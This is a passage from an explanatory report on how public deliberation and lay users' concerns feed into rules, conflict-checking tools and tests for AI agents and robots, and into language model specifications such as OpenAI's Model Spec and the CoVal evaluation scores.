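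After deliberation, people became more favourable to AI in some respects and less in others. Stanford CDDRL's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI*, a summary from the centre that houses the lab, reports that participants in several countries saw more benefits in AI afterwards. Fewer agreed that more proactive agents are intrusive, but fewer also agreed that people will feel less lonely with AI, which is the hope behind the robot's video calls.

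Participants still wanted control after learning more. They preferred to actively choose what an agent remembers about them, and wanted it to tell them when it was picking up on their emotions. They were also more willing to let an agent help with a relationship if the other person knew about it. The robot's developers might therefore tell the daughter that the robot had suggested the call.

### The Industry-Wide Forum on AI agents

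In November 2025 the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab held a similar event with six companies: Cohere, DoorDash, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle and PayPal. The lab's *People Shaping AI* describes how 503 people from the United States and India met online, discussed the briefing materials in small groups and questioned experts. Academics and non-profit organisations had checked the materials for balance and accuracy, and some also answered participants' questions.

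Participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were cautious about medical and financial ones. They were more open to high-risk tasks if the agent protected their privacy and left them in control, for instance by asking for approval before completing an action. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) adds that they consistently wanted to know when they were dealing with an agent. Both summaries give the direction of opinion but no percentages from before and after deliberation, so they don't show how many people changed their minds. The forum also didn't compare the public's answers with developers' answers, so it can't show whether deliberation brought their views closer together.

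Other evidence also shows support for approval steps. The Collective Intelligence Project's *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)* reports a poll of more than 1,000 people in several regions. About eight in ten preferred agents that ask before acting in high-stakes settings, even if asking made the agents slower. The students who tried OpenClaw also wanted it to ask before emailing a professor.

Accepting a delay in a survey is easier than living with one twenty times a day. In *Frontier AI Agents with collective input*, the Collective Intelligence Project acknowledges that more oversight takes more effort. People who have to approve every small step may stop reading the requests. The man already says yes to every call because refusing feels rude, so an extra request for approval would do little to help him, and it wouldn't help his daughter or his friend unless the robot asked them too.

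Participants in both countries preferred agents that adapt to a user's culture over standardised ones. They wanted the agent to ask about the user's customs instead of inferring them from location or language. A worry raised in both EHAZOP workshops was that a robot might interrupt someone who values silence or seclusion. The participants' preference suggests that the robot could ask the person when they like to be left alone.

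The forum provides evidence about preferences but little about whether lay people can find new hazards, because its organisers chose the proposals and participants rated them. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Industry-Wide Deliberative Forum Invites Public to Weigh In* describes the subject as decisions with "difficult tradeoffs with no simple answers", which fits value conflicts that somebody has already identified. Participants may well have mentioned new hazards in their small groups or in their questions to the experts. Researchers could search the transcripts for these and compare them with the companies' own lists.

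The companies that helped to convene the forum also have an interest in its results, because they sell agents or want to use them. *Toward Safe and Responsible AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026) presents the forums as one part of a programme for safe agents, alongside an industry consortium whose members include Stanford and all six companies. Siu is the lab's associate director. Cheng, Cheng and Siu hope that public deliberation will help society move towards collaboration with AI "rather than resistance or fear". People with that hope can still run a fair event, and the outside checks on the briefing materials help, but a balanced briefing does not make up for a missing proposal. If no proposal would keep agents out of a particular task altogether, participants may have supported approval steps partly because these steps were the most cautious option available. Organisers could reduce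 this problem by letting participants add their own proposals before the final survey.

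## Turning elicited hazards into rules and tests

Before a developer can act on a concern such as the EHAZOP groups' worry about disturbing a user's seclusion, someone has to describe it as a hazard, write a rule to prevent it, and devise a test of whether the agent follows the rule. The concern becomes more precise at each step, but part of it usually gets lost.

### From a complaint to a rule

The following example, including its rules and numbers, is invented. A man with a home robot sits in silence for an hour every evening. He used to spend that hour with his wife, and since her death he has kept it free of visitors and television. The robot detects a still face and an empty room, classifies him as lonely and offers to ring his daughter. He tells a workshop that this hour is the one time he doesn't want cheering up.

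A facilitator records the hazard:

The robot offers a video call while the user has chosen to be alone.

This description is useful because it includes both an action and the context that makes the action unsafe, but it leaves out the man's reason. A developer who reads only the hazard might replace the spoken offer with a silent message on the robot's screen. That would solve a problem with noise, but the robot would still be treating his mourning as something to fix. Keeping his own sentence next to the hazard in the record would take almost no effort.

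The developer then writes a rule of the form "when trigger then response":

when QuietTimeStarted then not OfferCall within 60 minutes

For an hour after quiet time starts, the robot must not offer a call. To write this rule, the developer had to decide how the robot would know that the man wants to be alone. In this version, he starts quiet time by pressing a button, so on evenings when he forgets, the rule doesn't apply and the robot may still offer a call. The robot could instead try to work out what he wants from his behaviour, but it would have to watch him more closely.

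The robot already has a rule about loneliness:

when LonelinessDetected then OfferCall within 10 minutes

Suppose quiet time starts at seven and the robot detects loneliness at five past. The loneliness rule requires an offer by quarter past, but the quiet-time rule forbids one until eight, so the robot must break one of them. If it detects loneliness at five to eight, however, it can wait until just after eight and keep both. The rules therefore conflict during the first 50 minutes of quiet time but not the last ten, and a developer who tests only a late case would think they were compatible.

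An exception to the loneliness rule removes the conflict:

when LonelinessDetected then OfferCall within 10 minutes unless quietTime then OfferLater

Here OfferLater means that the robot waits until quiet time is over and makes the offer only if the man still seems lonely.

### Who settles the conflict

The exception makes the two rules compatible by putting the man's solitude ahead of his possible need for company. His daughter may disagree, perhaps because she remembers that he stopped answering the phone after the funeral and worries about him spending an hour alone every evening. If they want different things for him, detecting loneliness more accurately won't resolve their disagreement.

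*Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (Silva Junior, Marsso and colleagues, 2026) offers one way to decide who should settle a conflict between rules. It distinguishes "hard ethics", which sets fixed limits such as safety requirements, from "soft ethics", which covers values such as autonomy and privacy that people can weigh differently in different contexts. In its example, a patient wearing a network of medical sensors withdraws consent to full monitoring while the system is tracking them outdoors. One rule requires the tracking to continue and another requires it to stop. Software can identify the two rules, but the people involved have to negotiate the answer.

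For the home robot, a call for help after a fall would belong with the fixed limits, and quiet time shouldn't block it. But the man should decide whether the robot can offer him company during quiet time, because it is his home and his time, and his daughter can still ring him. The developer has to choose a starting setting, but the man should be able to change it. If dementia prevented him from deciding, whoever had legal authority over his care should decide, after hearing from him and his daughter.

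Silva Junior and colleagues also link each rule to a goal that records the value behind it and where the requirement came from. In the case of the silent message, this would let a developer changing the rule two years later see that it was about mourning. The record would also need to include the daughter's objection, or the rule would look like something everyone had agreed on.

### The SLEEC method

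The rules in the example use a simplified form of a language for social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural (SLEEC) norms. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) describes the method in five stages. A team lists what the agent can sense and do, elicits rules from the people concerned, checks the rules for faults, builds them into the agent, and verifies that the agent follows them. The team can return to an earlier stage if it finds a problem. If it can't find a workable combination of rules and abilities, it should cancel the project, which Calinescu and colleagues regard as a good outcome. In principle, participants have more influence than in most consultations, because an objection can stop the agent from being built.

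To turn a general principle into a rule, the team looks for a proxy that the agent can check. For example, respect for autonomy might become "the user assents", which the robot can check by asking and using speech recognition. This step makes the rule workable but narrows the principle. The man says yes to every call because refusing feels rude, so his assent is a poor proxy for what he wants.

Rules in the language are built from events and measures. Events happen at a particular moment, like a smoke alarm going off, and their names start with a capital letter. Measures are facts the agent can look up when needed, such as whether the user is busy, and their names start with a small letter. A rule names a triggering event, any conditions, and a response, often with a deadline. Exceptions, called defeaters, begin with "unless" and can replace the response or cancel the rule.

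Calinescu and colleagues illustrate the method with ALMI, a project that prototyped a mobile robot with an arm for people with mild cognitive and physical impairments. Potential users and their carers at an Alzheimer's centre in Barcelona helped define the robot's two uses: assisting with a simple pasta dish and calling for help after a fall or in a fire. The sample rules cover three events.

| Rule | When | The robot must | Unless |
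|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | It is mealtime | Tell the user within 10 minutes | The user is busy, in which case it reminds them later |
| R2 | The smoke alarm goes off | Call emergency support within 2 minutes | No exception |
| R3 | Someone is on the floor | Call emergency support within 4 minutes | The person doesn't assent, in which case it must not call for 4 minutes |

Calinescu and colleagues say that "stakeholders" derived the rules but don't say who those stakeholders were. The Barcelona users helped choose what the robot would do, which is different from deciding when it may override them.

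When a rule has several exceptions, their order matters. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues, 2026) presents nine rules for a robot that helps people with diabetes during rehabilitation. Under one rule, the robot shows the next exercise after a minute's rest. If the patient has done too few repetitions, the robot encourages them instead. If it has already encouraged them, it asks how they want to continue. If they have a physical problem, it suspends the session and alerts a nurse. When more than one exception applies, the last one on the list takes priority.

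The man's robot also needs an exception for visitors, which forbids the offer while a friend is in the room. Suppose the friend arrives during quiet time and stays until nine. If the visitor exception comes last, it takes priority and the robot doesn't make the offer. If the quiet-time exception comes last, the robot postpones the offer until eight and makes it in front of the friend. Someone who reviewed the two exceptions separately could approve both and miss this conflict.

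### How software finds faults in the rules

Conflicts between rules are hard to find by reading because they depend on combinations of events and because different people often write the rules. Calinescu and colleagues describe two ways to search for conflicts automatically.

The first turns the rules into a mathematical model in which time advances in ticks. A program called a model checker then searches the possible sequences of events for one in which two rules can't both be kept, and reports it as a counterexample. The same search can find redundant rules, where obeying one rule always means obeying another.

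The second method translates the whole set of rules into logic. A solver, a program that looks for solutions to logical constraints, can then search for a possible history in which the agent obeys every rule. To check whether the robot can ever help an unconscious person, for instance, the solver looks for a history in which it does so while obeying every rule. If no such history exists, the solver produces a proof, which another program uses to identify the rules responsible.

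LEGOS-SLEEC, a tool that uses the second method, checks for five kinds of fault. The examples here, about the man's robot, are invented.

| Fault | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Vacuous conflict | Triggering a rule always leads to a broken rule | One rule requires an offer after loneliness, and another bans all offers |
| Situational conflict | Rules conflict in some situations | The robot detects loneliness five minutes into quiet time |
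| Redundancy | Removing a rule would allow nothing new | One rule bans offers for the whole quiet hour, and another bans them for its first half |
| Insufficiency | The agent can obey every rule and still do something people want to prevent | The robot makes no offer but texts the daughter that her father is sitting alone |
| Over-restrictiveness | The rules prevent something the agent needs to do | Quiet time bans all contact, including calls for help |

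The ALMI rules contained two of these faults. If the user falls and refuses help, and the smoke alarm goes off half a minute later, R2 requires a call within two minutes of the alarm while R3 still forbids one. The researchers proposed shortening the ban in R3 to one minute so that the robot can report the fire in time.

This works, but it weakens the user's refusal. After one minute, R3 no longer prevents the robot from calling for help about the fall, even if there is no fire. Making the smoke alarm an exception to the ban would have removed the same conflict and left the refusal in force at other times. The software would accept either repair, but a user who had just said no might care a great deal which one the team chose. Calinescu and colleagues do give the alarm priority when they describe the finished robot's controls.

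The other fault was more dangerous. An unconscious person can't assent, so R3 stopped the robot from calling for help when help was most needed. The researchers limited the ban to people who respond, so the robot needed a new ability to ask "Are you okay?" and check for a reply.

The insufficiency check is the most direct use for a list of hazards from lay people. An analyst can enter each hazard as a "concern", and the software looks for a way the agent could cause it while obeying all the rules. The search covers only the concerns entered, so a longer and more varied list makes the check more useful.

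The analyst must also be able to express the concern in terms of events and measures. "The robot offers a call while a visitor is present" requires a measure for visitors, which a camera could supply with some loss of privacy for the visitors. "It talks to me as if I were ill" has no obvious measure. A team that keeps only what the software can check will lose the second complaint, which may be the one that makes the man unplug the robot. The team should keep a separate list of hazards that fit no rule and ask users about them once the robot is in their homes.

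### Trials of the rule-checking tools

The main trial of these tools involved eight professionals: two engineers, a safety analyst, a doctor, a psychologist, a lawyer, a philosopher and an ethicist. Kolyakov, Marsso and colleagues (*LEGOS-SLEEC*, 2025) described what various systems could do and asked the participants to write rules. The participants and researchers then checked the rules together. The group wrote 233 rules, and the tool found 40 faults.

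Participants found the language slow and frustrating to write. If they misspelled the name of an event, forgot to define it or used the wrong type of data, the tool did not show what was wrong, so they had to guess. Its reports of conflicts were hard to follow because they listed the value of every measure at every moment. The systems in the researchers' collection had 25 measures on average, most of them irrelevant to a given conflict. When the rules were insufficient, the report gave an example of the problem but did not identify the rules that might need changing.

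None of the eight was a lay user of the systems. The trial shows that a lawyer or a doctor can contribute rules with the researchers' help, but it doesn't show that an older person or a relative could. If professionals struggled with undefined events, it would be unreasonable to expect the man to write in this language. A facilitator could write the rule for him and read it back in ordinary words, with an example of when it applies and one of when it doesn't.

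Kolyakov and colleagues then improved the tool so that it completes names automatically, flags mistakes and leaves out irrelevant values. A philosopher, a software engineer, a psychologist and a doctor each tried both versions, and all four resolved faults faster with the new one. However, they worked on different systems with each version, and part of the gain came from the automatic completion. The tool's help with insufficient rules was less useful when it suggested more than about four rules to look at.

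Reports in plain language may help people more. Kleijwegt, Getir Yaman and Calinescu (2025), in *Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs*, gave a language model the rules, the counterexample and a description of the system. The model described a situation in which the rules conflict, explained why, and suggested two repairs. Two small groups of experts in law, ethics and psychology tried this on ALMI and on a forest-monitoring drone, with 25 minutes for each task. Both groups fixed all four faults with the model's help and two out of four without it. They found the explanations helpful, though some of the suggested rules contained syntax errors.

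Both groups used the language model first, then worked on the other system without it. Tiredness may therefore have made the second task harder, although practice should have made it easier. The bigger limitation is that a fault counted as fixed once the checker no longer found it, even if the repair deleted a rule. Deleting the man's quiet hour, for example, would count as fixing its conflict with the loneliness rule. Someone who represents him has to see the repair before it goes into the robot, and an explanation in plain language makes this easier.

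### A test for the quiet hour

A team can begin to check an agent against its rules before building it. In the ALMI example, engineers had mistakenly designed the robot to finish its current task before responding to an emergency. The verification software found a sequence in which the robot was fetching ingredients when the user fell, and took more than the permitted four minutes to call for help. But this kind of check uses a model of the robot, so it doesn't test whether the real camera would notice the fall.

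De Sanctis and colleagues went further and ran their rules in software. They generated 750 test cases with random combinations of conditions and listed the actions the rules required in each. The software chose the required actions in all 750, usually in less than a tenth of a second. They also showed one rule working on ARI, the humanoid robot from the EHAZOP researchers' workshop.

In the 750 cases, though, the researchers supplied the conditions directly, so the robot never had to judge whether a patient was in pain. The results show that the software applies the rules correctly when its information is correct, but not whether the rules suit patients. Four academics who had published on SLEEC reviewed the rules, but no patients did.

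A test of the man's quiet hour would need to cover the robot's perception too. This one is invented, like the rule it tests.

| Part of the test | Specification |
|---|---|
| Situation | The user starts quiet time at seven and sits alone, still and unsmiling. The robot classifies the user as lonely at some point in the first 50 minutes |
| Permitted before eight | Staying silent; postponing the offer; answering if the user speaks; calling for help after a fall or a smoke alarm |
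| Forbidden before eight | Offering a call by voice, sound or screen; telling the daughter that the user seems lonely |
| Runs | 300 with quiet time, in varied lighting and with different postures, and 100 without it |
| Passing criterion | No forbidden action in the 300 runs, and an offer within ten minutes of detection in at least 95 of the other 100 |

The test includes the 100 runs without quiet time because otherwise a robot that never offered a call would pass. Each run lasts up to an hour, so most would have to use recorded or simulated sensor data, but some should take place in a furnished flat with an actor.

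Even 300 perfect runs don't prove that the robot will always keep the rule. If it broke the rule in 1% of quiet hours, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 independent runs would be:

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

A pass would therefore make a failure rate above 1% unlikely, provided the test conditions resembled the man's evenings. If the robot classified him as lonely every evening, a 1% failure rate would mean three or four interruptions a year. The developer might consider that excellent, but the man should have a say in whether it is good enough, because the number of runs and the passing criterion depend on how much an interruption matters.

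The test also can't show whether he minds an offer at one minute past eight, just as he is getting up from his chair. Somebody would have to ask him after he has had the robot for a few weeks.

The results belong in the same record as the hazard and the man's own words. *E-LENS* (Zhou and Chen, 2025) proposes a similar arrangement for AI ethics and applies it to software that shortlists job applicants. It uses STPA to help build an assurance case, a structured argument that links users' requirements to evidence that the system meets them. Under this proposal, ethics experts or regulators validate the evidence. The people who supplied the requirements could also check it, since they are well placed to notice when a test has missed their point.

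### Public input to specifications for language models

Many software agents run on language models, whose developers write specifications in ordinary prose. These specifications are easier for the public to comment on than SLEEC rules, but much less exact.

The best-known early exercise was Collective Constitutional AI, which Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project ran in 2023. Anthropic was already training its models with a written list of principles, which it calls a constitution. In the exercise, about 1,000 Americans proposed principles for a public constitution and voted on one another's proposals. Anthropic trained a model on the public constitution and compared it with one trained on the company's constitution. According to *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), the model trained on the public constitution performed as well or better.

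The exercise had a small effect on Anthropic's products. In 2024 the company added one principle from it, about respecting disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models. The public constitution left out proposals that divided the participants, so the exercise was better at finding agreement than at preserving objections. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* criticises the process as a kind of majority rule, because the chosen principles apply to all the model's users, including those who disagree with them.

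OpenAI has consulted people about its Model Spec, the public document that sets out how its models should behave. Pilot studies with about 1,000 people informed some of the changes in the version it announced in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025). OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), published that August, gives a fuller account of the process. It also reports about 1,000 participants, who lived in 19 countries, with about a third in the United States. All could read English.

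OpenAI compared its Model Spec with people's judgments without asking them to read it. Each participant saw between 5 and 20 requests to a chatbot, on subjects where people could reasonably want different answers, with four possible responses to each request. Participants ranked the responses, explained their choices, and rated or wrote criteria for a good answer. A language model then ranked the same responses according to the Model Spec, and its rankings agreed with the participants' about 80% of the time. If this figure counts pairs of responses, as seems likely, random guessing would have agreed 50% of the time.

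Agreement was high on honesty and fairness. People disagreed with the Model Spec most often about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. Researchers and language models both turned these disagreements into proposed changes, which then went through the company's internal review. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), a news summary, gives the main outcomes:

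- OpenAI clarified that its models may write political content for a broad or unspecified audience.
- It refused to allow more political content tailored to particular people, which many participants wanted, because of the risk of targeting individuals on a large scale.
- It put off allowing erotica for consenting adults, which participants also supported, until it had done more research and product development.

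OpenAI's reason for the first refusal shows a weakness in the method. Participants considered each request on its own, so they had little reason to think about what would happen if a campaign used a chatbot to write a million tailored messages. The company had grounds for overruling them, but it could also have explained the risk and asked again. It did not show participants the final proposals, and it acknowledges that it may have misinterpreted their answers.

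The 80% figure may also be partly due to earlier training, since the language model that applied the Model Spec had already been trained on data about human preferences, as OpenAI points out. OpenAI also chose the requests, so people could object only to problems that came up in them. The requests concerned only what a chatbot says, so someone who objects to an agent sending an email without showing it to them first would have had no way to say so.

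OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that anyone at the company can propose changes to the spec, and that staff from several departments give final approval. Public feedback regularly influences the spec, as do internal testing, policy changes and new products. Some of the spec's guidance concerns agents, such as advice to avoid irreversible actions and unpleasant surprises.

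The Model Spec contains hard rules, which users can't change, and defaults, which they can. This partly answers the objection about majority rule, because someone who dislikes a default can ask for something else. But a setting the user controls doesn't protect anyone else. The man's daughter, for example, can't change the instructions he gives his robot. OpenAI also says that public input is less likely to change rules at the higher levels, where users have the least freedom to opt out.

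*Decentralising LLM Alignment* (2025) argues that when projects collect people's preferences to train language models, participants supply information but have no power over the resulting model. Participants in OpenAI's exercise had some influence, since it led to changes in the text, but they had no right to make decisions. The company chose the questions, interpreted the answers and approved the changes.

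### Evaluations with criteria from the public

Alongside its 2026 account, OpenAI released a set of scenarios that test whether its models follow the Model Spec. Tests like these can show that a model breaks a written rule, but not that a rule is missing. People outside the company can look for missing rules by writing their own tests. On the Collective Intelligence Project's Weval platform, for example, outside groups can set questions in a field they know and say what a good answer should contain.

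*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to OpenAI's consultation, shows most clearly how such tests can be scored. It used criteria that participants had rated or written. For each request, participants rated six criteria from −10 (a response should avoid this) to 10 (a response should do this), and they could add their own. After cleaning, the data contained 986 requests and about 15,000 criteria.

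In the cleaning step, a language model filtered out criteria that were unclear, irrelevant, self-contradictory or too subjective to apply. Some removals were obviously right, since nobody can use a criterion that says only "Yes". But people often express a new worry vaguely at first, and there was no facilitator to ask what they meant.

In the full version of CoVal, each criterion that a response satisfies changes its score by:

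average rating × *n*^(1/4)

where *n* is the number of people who rated the criterion. The researchers add these up and divide by the highest score that a response could achieve. The fourth root gives more weight to criteria that many people have rated, but only slightly. If 16 people give a criterion an average of 5, it is worth 5 × 2 = 10 points. A criterion that one person wrote and rated at 10 is also worth 10 points. Nobody else saw the criteria that participants added, so a single person's view can count for as much as a moderate preference among 16.

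This protects unusual ideas, but the average hides disagreement about criteria that many people rated. Suppose 16 people consider whether a chatbot should encourage a lonely person to ring a relative. Twelve rate this at 6. The other four, who have good reason to avoid their families, rate it at −10. The average is (12 × 6 − 4 × 10) / 16 = 2, so the criterion is worth 4 points, and a chatbot that gives this encouragement scores higher. If eight people had rated it at 10 and eight at −10, the criterion would have been worth nothing, the same as if everyone had been indifferent.

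A shorter version of CoVal keeps at most four highly rated criteria for each request and tries to remove conflicts. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that this version often reflects the dominant views among their participants. For a request about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, some people wanted the answer to leave out religious commentary unless the user asked for it, while others wanted it to explain the Islamic context. The short version includes neither criterion, so its readers would not know that people had disagreed.

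Some conflicts also remained in the short version. One case involved a parent who wanted help talking to a child about the family's beliefs on being gay. Under the short version, the model should avoid expressing personal opinions but also affirm same-sex relationships as morally equal to heterosexual ones. Many people, quite possibly including the parent, would see that affirmation as an opinion.

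To test the scores, Hitzig and colleagues asked 982 people, 297 of them new to the project, to rank fresh responses to 140 of the requests. When two responses had different scores, individuals preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60% of the time. The scores matched the group's overall ranking on about 75% of pairs. An evaluation can therefore represent a group fairly well but predict an individual member's preferences poorly.

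Developers could avoid some of this loss by publishing the spread of ratings alongside the average, and by separately reporting a model's scores from the people who objected most. In the example of the lonely person, the developer would see that the encouragement pleased 12 people and seriously bothered four. The developer could then change the chatbot to ask whether there is anyone the person would like to talk to, instead of suggesting a relative, and have all 16 people rate the new version.
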